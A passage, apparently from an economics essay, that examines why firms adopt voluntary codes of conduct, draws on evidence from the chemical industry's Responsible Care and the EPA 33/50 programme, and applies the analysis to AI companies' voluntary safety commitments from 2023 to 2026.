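| 20% | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 8.9 |

An agreement may also let the firm choose a cheaper method. If that method cost 20% less, a firm facing an 80% chance of legislation would agree to everything the law would have required.

The public can lose if the firm acts before the talks begin. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, assume that a regulator has to work to get a law passed, for example by gathering evidence. If the firm has already made a modest cut, the regulator has less to gain from that work, so a law becomes less likely. In the example, if the firm first cuts 3 units by itself and the chance of a law drops from 80% to 40%, the largest cut it would accept in the talks falls from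 8.9 to 6.7 units.

The same early cut would help the public if the regulator could legislate but not negotiate, because the cut would remain in place if the law failed. Fleckinger and Glachant therefore consider voluntary action and negotiated agreements a poor combination. However, if the regulator's efforts affect the strictness of the law but not its chance of passing, the early cut leaves the public neither better nor worse off.

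With several firms, free riding makes an agreement less likely but need not prevent one. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that when an industry faces a tax unless it meets a joint target, a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. The firms that sign in this situation could be identical to the rest, though an outsider might conclude that they were the careful ones.

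### Lighter treatment from a regulator

A firm that expects regulation anyway may adopt a code to influence how the regulator treats it. One might expect clean firms to do this, and *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements* (González, 2011) explains how they could benefit.

Suppose that firms' pollution does between 0 and 10 of damage per unit of output, with firms spread evenly across that range. A regulator that cannot tell the firms apart taxes them all at the average, 5. Firms below 5 then have reason to prove how clean they are and pay a lower tax. Once they do, the average among the rest is 7.5, so the regulator raises their tax to that level, and firms between 5 and 7.5 now want to prove their damage too. If proof costs nothing, this continues until every firm has revealed its damage. If proof costs 1 per unit of output, it stops when all the firms below 8 have done so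 and the others pay 9.

González shows that a scheme in which firms pay for audits to reduce their tax bills can make society worse off. The tax only moves money from firms to the government, while the audits use up real resources. If the audits didn't change anyone's output, their whole cost would be wasted.

Heyes (2005), in *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion*, reached the less obvious conclusion that firms with high compliance costs may be the ones that regulate themselves, to show the regulator what kind of firm they are and obtain lenient treatment if a law is passed. González attributes the difference between the two results to the type of regulation. A uniform tax is unfair to clean firms, while a uniform requirement to cut pollution is hardest on firms whose cuts are expensive.

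A firm can show that its costs are high by taking costly voluntary measures, because a high-cost firm has more to gain from leniency. If lenient treatment is worth 5 to a high-cost firm and 2 to a low-cost firm, and voluntary measures cost them 4 and 3 respectively, only the high-cost firm benefits from taking them. Once the law is in force, that firm has obtained its concession and no longer needs to demonstrate its costs, so its performance may get worse. A low-cost firm may hold back from voluntary measures for fear of strict enforcement, as Maxwell notes in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*. Outsiders may therefore be wrong to assume that the firms following a code find it easy, since these may be the firms that find it harder.

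Some evidence suggests that regulators reward voluntary action. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of American facilities that committed to look for their own violations, found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities, which also had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. The evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Inspectors may have trusted the commitment only when a facility's record supported it.

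A firm that adopts a code to win favourable treatment from a regulator has to convince only that agency, so it has little need of a public logo. It also has no reason to recruit competitors, since it wants the regulator to treat it as an exception.

### A reputation that competitors share

An accident at one firm can harm careful competitors if the public cannot tell the firms apart. People may infer that the whole industry uses the same dangerous methods, and legislators may respond by regulating all of it. Unlike the reputation of a club such as ISO 14001, an industry's shared reputation affects every firm in it, including those that have not joined a club.

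Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written codes of environmental management. Most were in industries that the public distrusted. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled a huge quantity of oil, and public opinion of the entire oil industry fell. The American Petroleum Institute launched an environmental code the following year. (The chemical industry had faced a similar problem since the Bhopal disaster of 1984.)

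Whether an industry adopts a code seems to depend less on how much harm it does than on whether people see its benefits. Nash contrasts chemical manufacturers, which mostly sell to other manufacturers, with drug companies. A 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to drug side effects, yet the pharmaceutical industry had no plans for a code. Patients notice when a medicine makes them better, but few people think about the chemicals in their household goods.

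A code can protect a shared reputation by preventing accidents or by improving public opinion. Improving opinion may be cheaper, and a code designed to do so can succeed without changing conduct, which is symbolic adoption by a whole industry. But executives do not always believe this will work. American forestry companies commissioned polls and learned that about 55% of respondents thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. Their association's board decided that public relations would not be enough and that credibility required "clear behavioral changes".

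Firms that want to protect a shared reputation, unlike those that sign a code to stand out, should want their most careless competitor to join and improve. The American textile association's code was closer to advertising. The association hoped the code would distinguish its members' products from imports. It did not require members to adopt the code, and only about a third did. Those adopters tended to supply brands such as Levi's that had their own codes.

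### Staff, imitation and conviction

Employees may accept lower pay, work harder or stay longer at a firm whose conduct they approve of. Fleckinger and Glachant list motivating workers and managers among the market reasons for voluntary action, alongside attracting investors and environmentally minded customers. If firms adopted codes mainly for their effect on employees, those that depend on scarce specialists should adopt stricter codes than those that can easily replace their staff. Firms should also consult employees about the rules and worry about resignations when relaxing them.

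Firms may also adopt a code by imitation. A manager who does not know whether a code is worthwhile may copy a successful competitor, assuming that the competitor has worked it out. If the competitor was also copying, an entire industry can adopt a code because one firm guessed that it was worthwhile. Imitators are likely to sign soon after prominent competitors, copy their wording, and adopt rules that have little to do with their own risks.

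Some firms join to learn. The EPA held conferences for firms in its toxic chemicals programme, and other government programmes offered case studies and access to consultants. Such a firm would probably send engineers to the meetings and lose interest once it had learned what it needed. It has no particular reason to publicise its membership.

Managers may also adopt a rule because they believe it is right. The best evidence of this belief is that the firm keeps the rule when doing so is expensive, competitors have dropped it and nobody outside would notice a breach. Such evidence is rare, partly because outsiders seldom learn how a firm behaves when nobody is watching. A firm in a fiercely competitive market may also be unable to afford to keep an expensive rule for long, even if its managers believe in it.

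Conviction can also result from adopting a code. Nash suggests that codes could change managers' values by giving them new objectives, such as promoting the diversity of habitats in a forest. A manager who signed under pressure may sincerely defend the code ten years later, so sincerity today is weak evidence of why the manager signed.

### Founders and later joiners

Most firms probably have more than one reason. Suppose a code costs a firm 5 a year and brings three benefits worth 2 each: easier recruitment, a lower risk of legislation and customers' goodwill. The firm signs because the benefits total 6, but it would leave if any one of them disappeared. It is therefore more useful to ask what the firm would do without a particular benefit than to ask which benefit was the real motive.

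Large firms have more reason than small ones to found a code, because they bear more of the damage to a shared reputation and can more easily pay the fixed cost of writing the rules. If an accident at any firm costs the industry 100, split by market share, a firm with 40% of the market loses 40 and one with 2% loses 2. A code that reduces the yearly chance of such an accident by ten percentage points is then worth 4 a year to the large firm and 0.2 to the small one.

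The small firm may still join later to keep a large customer, even if it does not care about the industry's reputation or expect a law. Nash reports that trade associations first used codes mainly to improve public opinion and forestall regulation, but later imposed them on suppliers and distributors as a condition of doing business. Under the chemical distributors' code, members were in turn to stop dealing with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it.

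Refusing to sign also becomes more conspicuous as a code spreads. Nobody asks why a firm hasn't signed when only two out of twenty have, but once eighteen have signed, the remaining two have to explain themselves. The text and the early signatures are therefore the best evidence of why a code exists, while later signatures mostly show the disadvantages of staying out. Averaging over all the signatories would mix these two kinds of evidence.

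### A firm that believes in a rule and profits from it

A firm's motive is hardest to identify when it sincerely thinks a rule is necessary and also gains when its competitors have to follow it. Both its belief and its commercial interest lead it to sign the code, support a law and criticise firms that resist, so its conduct does not show which matters more.

Belief in a rule and the pursuit of competitive advantage lead a firm to act differently only when circumstances change. A firm that believes in the rule should welcome an equally safe method that competitors can adopt cheaply, even if the firm loses its advantage. It should also be willing to drop the rule if new research shows that it is unnecessary, and should go on supporting it if competitors catch up and the advantage disappears.

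DuPont's record on CFCs illustrates how seldom a firm's concern about harm can be separated from its commercial motives. The company fought regulation while substitutes were unprofitable, and by the time it acted on stronger evidence in 1988, a phase-out also suited its business. Its earlier resistance suggests that concern alone was not enough to make it act while the evidence was weaker. The record does not show whether profit alone would have been enough, because DuPont never faced a situation in which a phase-out was profitable but the evidence indicated that CFCs were safe.

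Managers' belief in a rule may also depend on whether they profit from it. Those who have invested in a safer technology often hear from its engineers about the danger it reduces, and they have little reason to look for flaws in an argument that favours their product. They can be sincere and still be wrong about the rule. A regulator should therefore give their sincerity less weight than the opinion of scientists with no stake in the outcome, or of a competitor that supports the rule even though it expects to lose by it.

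## What earlier industries' codes show about motive

A firm's reason for adopting a code should affect when it joins, what it wants from its competitors and how it behaves afterwards.

| Reason for adopting | Who joins first | Does it want competitors to join? | Does it want a law? | Does it accept outside audits? | What does it do when unobserved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality signal | Careful firms | No, a signal that everyone has is worthless | Has no need of one | Yes, they make the signal credible | Stays as careful as it was before |
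| Raising rivals' costs | Firms that can comply cheaply | Yes, above all those that would find it expensive | Yes | Yes, for competitors | Has little to save by slackening |
| Shared limit | Firms that fear being undercut | Yes, all of them | Yes, if it binds everyone equally | Yes, for everyone including itself | Slackens if it expects others to |
| Forestalling regulation | Firms that the law would cost most | Yes, enough to satisfy legislators | No | Only as far as legislators insist | Does as little as it can |
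| Shared reputation | Large, well-known firms | Yes, especially the most careless | Only if it would restore trust | Yes, if they prevent accidents | Prevents accidents but may neglect less visible harm |
| Lighter treatment from a regulator | Firms that inspectors often visit or punish | No, it wants to be an exception | No | Yes, by the regulator | Neglects whatever the regulator does not check |

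Symbolic adoption has no row because a firm could sign for any of these reasons and then change nothing.

Conduct that nobody observes is the hardest to study, but researchers had an unusual opportunity to do so in the American chemical industry. Since 1987 the EPA has collected plants' own reports of their toxic releases in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants above a certain size must report their releases even if their owners have not signed a code, so researchers can compare signatories with other firms on a measure that the code's sponsor does not control.

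### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox reports that other chemical companies' share prices fell too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives polling figures showing that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

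The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made adopting it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 member firms produced most of the industry's output. A handful of sulphuric acid producers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation, and it still lobbied for its members.

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the safe use of products after sale. They required firms to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target. A firm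 could comply by redesigning a production line or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none.

The association tightened its supervision slowly. Nash reports that at first only a consultant knew how individual members were doing, and that members had no deadline. In 1996 the board told them to put every practice in place by the end of 1999 and began giving a committee the names of firms that were behind. In 2000 it decided to rank members on some aspects of performance, but it shared the ranking only with members.

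Members could get an external review from 1994, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a firm had a system, such as a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the system worked. The firm owned the report and could keep it private. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme began requiring third-party certification for all participants in 2005.

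### What the design suggests

The pollution code set no shared limit because it did not say how much pollution was too much, so a member could not show that a competitor had broken it. The association also had no outside checks or penalties, which a firm worried about cheating should want. Antitrust law helps explain the lack of penalties, but it did not prevent the association from requiring audits, as the 2005 rule shows.

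The design is even less consistent with an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Competitors could avoid the code by staying out of the association. Members also held workshops on good practice and committed, under the tenth principle, to helping others who made or handled chemicals. This would make compliance cheaper for competitors.

Protecting a shared reputation and forestalling regulation are both more plausible motives. There is some evidence for the second. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite research by Givel, who drew on previously confidential documents from the association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But the two motives overlap, because legislators are likely to regulate an industry that the public distrusts.

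Chemical distributors adopted a similar code in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly. Nash reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a check of their written policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing them.

The distributors had a different audience, the chemical manufacturers who supplied them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and their contracts let them inspect distributors' premises. A distributor with many suppliers faced many inspections, each with its own procedure, and a single outside audit was meant to replace them. Manufacturers could read an audit report and switch distributors, whereas the public could not tell one chemical company from another.

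Customers later put similar pressure on the manufacturers. After Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that they would require their direct suppliers to have ISO 14001 certification, the chemical association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. The association's move to compulsory certification may therefore be better evidence of what its members needed in 2005 than of why they adopted the code in 1989.

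### Which firms belonged

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A plant that releases more pollution may simply be bigger or make a dirtier product, so King and Lenox adjusted for both. They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as heavily as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally release given its number of employees and branch of the industry, and measured how far it was above or below that figure. To find out how well known the firms were, they asked business students in New York whether they recognised each firm's name or brands.

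In 1990, members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also operated in dirtier branches of the industry, and their plants released more pollution than similar plants in the same branch.

Firms were more likely to join if they were large, well known or concentrated on chemicals. This favours the shared-reputation explanation, since such firms lose most when the public turns against the industry. The pollution results count against the idea that the code separated careful firms from careless ones. Dirty firms may have joined because they had the most to learn, or because a law would have cost them the most. They may also have wanted what King and Lenox call a form of insurance, since after an accident a member could cite the code in court or in public as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

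Members may have been less dirty than they looked. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more fully than other firms did. Members may also have needed fewer workers for the same output, which would make their pollution look high for their size.

Another problem is that most members in 1990 had joined an association that lobbied for them, then stayed when it added a code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger count 126 member firms in their data in 1988, the year before Responsible Care began, and 142 in 2001. The members' characteristics may therefore reflect which firms wanted a lobbyist more than which wanted Responsible Care.

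Firms that joined after 1990 knew about the code from the start. They tended to be larger than non-members and to pollute more than similar firms, but being well known no longer clearly affected whether a firm joined. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations.

### Whether members became cleaner

Members did not improve faster than other firms after 1990. In King and Lenox's main models, they improved more slowly relative to similar plants. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

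Some of the gap could reflect lasting differences between members and non-members that King and Lenox had not measured, so they also used a "fixed-effects" model, which compares each firm with itself over time. In this model the gap was no longer significant. The firm-level estimate grew but became much less precise, because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The result is too uncertain to establish that membership made firms worse, and it does not support the claim that membership made them better.

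King and Lenox also examined total releases, without comparing each plant to its branch of the industry. The yearly rate of reduction was 11 or 12 percentage points higher after 1990 than before among firms outside the association, but only 1 or 2 points higher among members. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. Estimates for individual plants were more favorable to members, whose plants did cut releases faster after 1990, though the increase in their rate was still smaller than at other firms' plants.

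King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to firms that had not joined, and that the resulting pressure made them clean up. If so, the code raised non-members' costs. But this would be weak evidence that members intended to raise those costs, since they had done little to make the code demanding and a non-member could escape the pressure by joining. Non-members may also have cleaned up because data on their chemical releases had begun to be published shortly before.

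The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction while doing only what non-members were also doing.

### Comparing similar plants

Firms choose whether to join, which makes the effect of membership hard to measure. If firms join because they find pollution hard to reduce, members will improve slowly even if the code helps them. If they join because they were about to clean up anyway, the code will look more effective than it is.

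Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Their approach relied on the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana is covered too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there should result from membership.

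This method assumes that Dow does not apply what it learns in New Jersey to its other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests showed no sign of a problem, though such tests cannot prove the assumption. The method cannot work for firms with only one plant, so the researchers used other factors for the full sample, including whether the firm had belonged to the association before 1989. This choice is less convincing because whatever made a firm want the association's lobbying in 1988 may also have affected how it ran its plants later.

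An early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no clear effect on pollution per employee. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so a large reduction was very unlikely. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their pollution per employee by 7% to 9% relative to comparable plants.

The version published in 2013 used data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and found a worse result. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The estimate changed a lot between versions, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

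An increase would fit the insurance motive, in which a firm joins under pressure from campaigners or neighbours and then spends less on reducing pollution once the pressure eases. It would also fit the motive of forestalling regulation, if members thought the code had already satisfied legislators. It is hard to reconcile with the code working as a signal of quality, because members were dirtier to begin with and did not catch up. The results are compatible with a pooling outcome, in which outsiders can learn nothing about a firm from the fact that it signed.

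Both pollution studies cover Responsible Care before certification became compulsory, so they cannot show whether firms that accepted outside audits would have behaved the same way.

### Accidents and neighbours

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and found that membership did help prevent accidents. The code therefore seems to have changed some conduct even without compulsory outside checks, so it would be wrong to call the whole programme symbolic.

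A firm that wants to protect the industry's reputation should care more about explosions than about routine emissions, which few people notice. The contrast between the two results fits that explanation well. But a firm also has its own reasons to prevent accidents, which destroy equipment and stop production. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Members may simply have followed the parts of the code that saved them money.

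Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized member firms that points to similar priorities. Some said the code had little effect beyond making them write down what they already did, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. Yet almost all had become more involved with their local communities, and many interviewees thought this was the whole purpose of Responsible Care. All 16 had also started checking the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals. These changes affected people who might complain about a firm or cause an accident it would be blamed for.

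### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme of 1991 offers a different test, because a regulator invited the firms and no trade association was involved. Its goals were to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA first wrote to the 509 companies with the largest releases and then to thousands of others. Of the 10,167 firms invited, 1,294 accepted, and these firms had produced 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

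Participants had to file a plan, and more than 82% set specific targets, but nobody could enforce them. The EPA promised public recognition, but a researcher had to work even to get the participants' names. The agency also called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that firms would not face extra scrutiny for refusing to join or get relief for joining.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested several motives on the same firms. They compared 165 manufacturers that joined in 1991 with 160 that did not, then followed most of them until 1995. They adjusted for size, industry, past releases and other differences.

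Firms that had recently been in trouble with regulators were more likely to join. In the two years before the programme, 42% of participants had faced an enforcement action under the clean air laws, compared with 10% of other firms. Participants were also much larger, averaging about 34,000 employees against 5,000, so one would expect more encounters with inspectors. After the adjustments, a previous enforcement action still raised the chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

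Participants then seem to have received lighter treatment, despite what the EPA had said. Between 1989–91 and 1992–95, the yearly chance of an inspection at a participant's facility fell from 32% to 30%, while for other firms it rose from 25% to 28%. Enforcement actions became more common for both groups, but rose less for participants (from 5.2% to 7.5% a year) than for other firms (from 6.1% to 10.6%). With adjustments, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%.

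The estimates control for how much each facility had released the year before, so inspectors were not simply leaving cleaner plants alone. The firms with the most to gain from lighter treatment were more likely to join, and participants received it. Together, these results are the best evidence in either programme for a particular motive, but they are not proof. A firm that had just faced an enforcement action might also have wanted the EPA's technical help, or might already have been planning to replace the equipment that led to the action.

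### Emissions, boycotts and rivals

Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, while the other firms that reported releases cut theirs by 42.9%. Between 1988 and 1990, participants in Innes and Sam's sample had cut their releases by 18.5% and the others by 35.5%. This contradicts critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already nearly met the goals.

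Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. They corrected statistically for firms' choosing to join, but other researchers found a much smaller effect or none. Between 70% and 85% of the estimated effect came in the first year. That is quick for firms that had only just filed their plans, so some may have been finishing projects they had begun earlier.

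The evidence on boycotts is weak. Innes and Sam found that firms were somewhat more likely to join if campaigners were boycotting a product in their industry, but the result was significant only in their most elaborate model, and then only at the 10% level. None of the firms in the sample had faced a boycott themselves. They may still have joined to avoid one, since a threat that works never has to be carried out, but the study measured exposure to a possible threat rather than the threat itself.

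Firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others. This counts against signalling to shoppers, who would in any case have struggled to find out which firms had joined.

Innes and Sam found more support for the idea that firms joined to forestall regulation. After the adjustments, firms were more likely to join if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large conservation group. The unadjusted averages showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, so this finding depends on the statistical model. Firms in those states may also have joined because their managers and employees cared more about pollution.

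Their test of raising rivals' costs could not isolate that motive. They reasoned that firms that did a lot of research and had few competitors would gain most from stricter rules. Firms that spent more on research were somewhat more likely to join, but having fewer competitors made no significant difference. Research also makes it cheaper to reduce pollution, which would encourage a firm to join whatever its motive, and firms with few competitors can more easily organise to forestall a law.

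A better test would be whether participants later asked the EPA to make the targets compulsory or argued that their voluntary cuts made a rule unnecessary. Arco made a similar request to the first when it asked California to base its rules on Arco's own gasoline.

### Why membership cannot prove motive

Large firms were more likely to take part in both programmes, but that alone does not show why they joined, because almost every explanation predicts it. Large firms have more at stake in a shared reputation, attract more inspectors and have more to lose from a new law.

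Averages can also hide firms with opposite motives. Lenox describes a few large and relatively clean companies, such as Dow and DuPont, that kept Responsible Care going, alongside many dirtier ones that joined for protection. Suppose ten such leaders pollute 20% less than similar firms and thirty followers pollute 20% more. The average member then pollutes 10% more than similar firms, so the code seems to attract mainly heavy polluters seeking protection, even though its founders were relatively clean.

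The rules of a code affect who joins, whatever its founders intended. Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Dirty firms may therefore have joined Responsible Care because nobody checked compliance, so their membership is weak evidence of why Dow or DuPont wanted the code.

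Departures can be more revealing, particularly if a firm leaves when the rules tighten. After the chemical association began identifying lagging members, some reportedly resigned under the pressure to improve. They had been content to belong while their progress was private, which suggests that they valued the name more than the practices. The nine distributors that refused an on-site audit are harder to interpret. Some may have had poor practices to hide, but a small distributor with good practices might also have decided that membership was not worth the cost of an audit.

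## AI safety commitments as signals of quality

AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so there is no record of every developer's conduct going back to before the first pledges. Outsiders who want to know which companies are careful have had to rely mostly on what the companies promise and what they choose to publish.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described four ways a company can make a promise costly: make a public statement that it would be embarrassed to go back on, spend money at the outset that it can never recover, accept costs that fall due later, or spend money at the outset that it can earn back over time, depending on how it acts. Any of these makes a promise easier to believe, but a promise reveals quality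 only if it costs a careless developer more than a careful one.

### The joint pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

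The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for the September signatories, contains eight commitments. Companies would have their own staff and outside experts test major new models for dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming), and would work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and prioritise research on risks to society. Finally, they would build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, which most of them presumably already wanted to do.

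The signatories accepted no inspections or penalties, and they intended the commitments to last only until laws covered substantially the same issues. The promises about particular models at first applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and in the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best, so neither version covered products already on sale. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect their decisions to release a model, which meant a developer could find something alarming and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

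Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included xAI and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All sixteen promised better risk management, more accountability and more openness. The most specific promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to state the threshold at which the company would treat a risk as intolerable and how it would keep risks below it. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to punish one that missed the deadline.

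Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from Paris that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had published or updated a framework, and that OpenAI had released a progress update. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy. At least eight of the sixteen had therefore published something by the deadline, and possibly more, since Wildeford was only giving examples.

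President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment (behaviour that the developer did not intend), and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
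2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump described it as morally binding. It still goes further than the 2023 commitments, whose signatories never agreed to let an outsider assess their controls as a whole. But each company chooses its own controls, so one with modest controls could pass the audit. The choice of auditor also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells accredited audits and would benefit from strict requirements for auditors.

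CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders could at least see if a company missed one of these dates, but they could not see whether it had broken most of the 2023 promises.

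### How the 2023 signatories differed

By the summer of 2024 nearly every well-known American developer had signed at least one pledge. This looks like a pooling outcome.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured how much the 16 signatories differed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and based each indicator on a passage from the text. As evidence, they used only material that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

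The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13% (four indicators). The fact of signing alone therefore did not distinguish these two companies.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better matched the early signatories' business practices. However, six of the first seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. These six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, below the September group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early.

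Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 barely develop models of their own, so their zeros may reflect a poorly targeted commitment more than carelessness. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but it was inflated because companies that made no such content received full marks. The eight companies that did make it averaged 84%.

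The scores measure the evidence a company has published, which may not reflect how well it behaves. A company may protect its model weights carefully but not describe how, because the description could help a thief. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. There are also no scores from before the pledge, so a company that scores well may, like the certified factories, have been just as careful before it signed.

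Even so, the differences are probably informative. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has experts grade AI companies on safety, ranked Anthropic first, with only a C+, and OpenAI second in its July 2025 index. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first and Anthropic second. The institute judged much more than the White House commitments, so the agreement on the top two is some reason to think that both rankings measured something real. But both relied heavily on what companies disclose, so they could share a bias towards companies that publish a lot.

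### Who might reward a careful developer

Signatories have been fairly open about whom they hope to reassure. The 2023 White House text describes red-teaming as essential for "building successful products" and for public confidence. The 2026 Accord refers to building trust with "customers and the public", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). At the signing, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. Evidence that these audiences reward safety is much weaker than the comparable evidence from the clothing trade, where Distelhorst and Locke could count orders.

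What companies publish indirectly suggests what business customers value. All 16 signatories reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and 15 reported what their models should not be used for. Only one disclosed a programme against insider threats, and only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Customers need the first two kinds of information to use the product. If they also paid more for products from well-run laboratories, we would expect more companies to advertise how well they are run. The pattern is consistent with much of the harm from AI falling on people who are not customers, though some companies may have withheld information for security reasons.

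Some investors want more information about how companies oversee their use of AI. In 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards do this. Crowell & Moring connect the recommendation to the Accord's board committee. The recommendation does not show that careful developers can raise money more cheaply, and it covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

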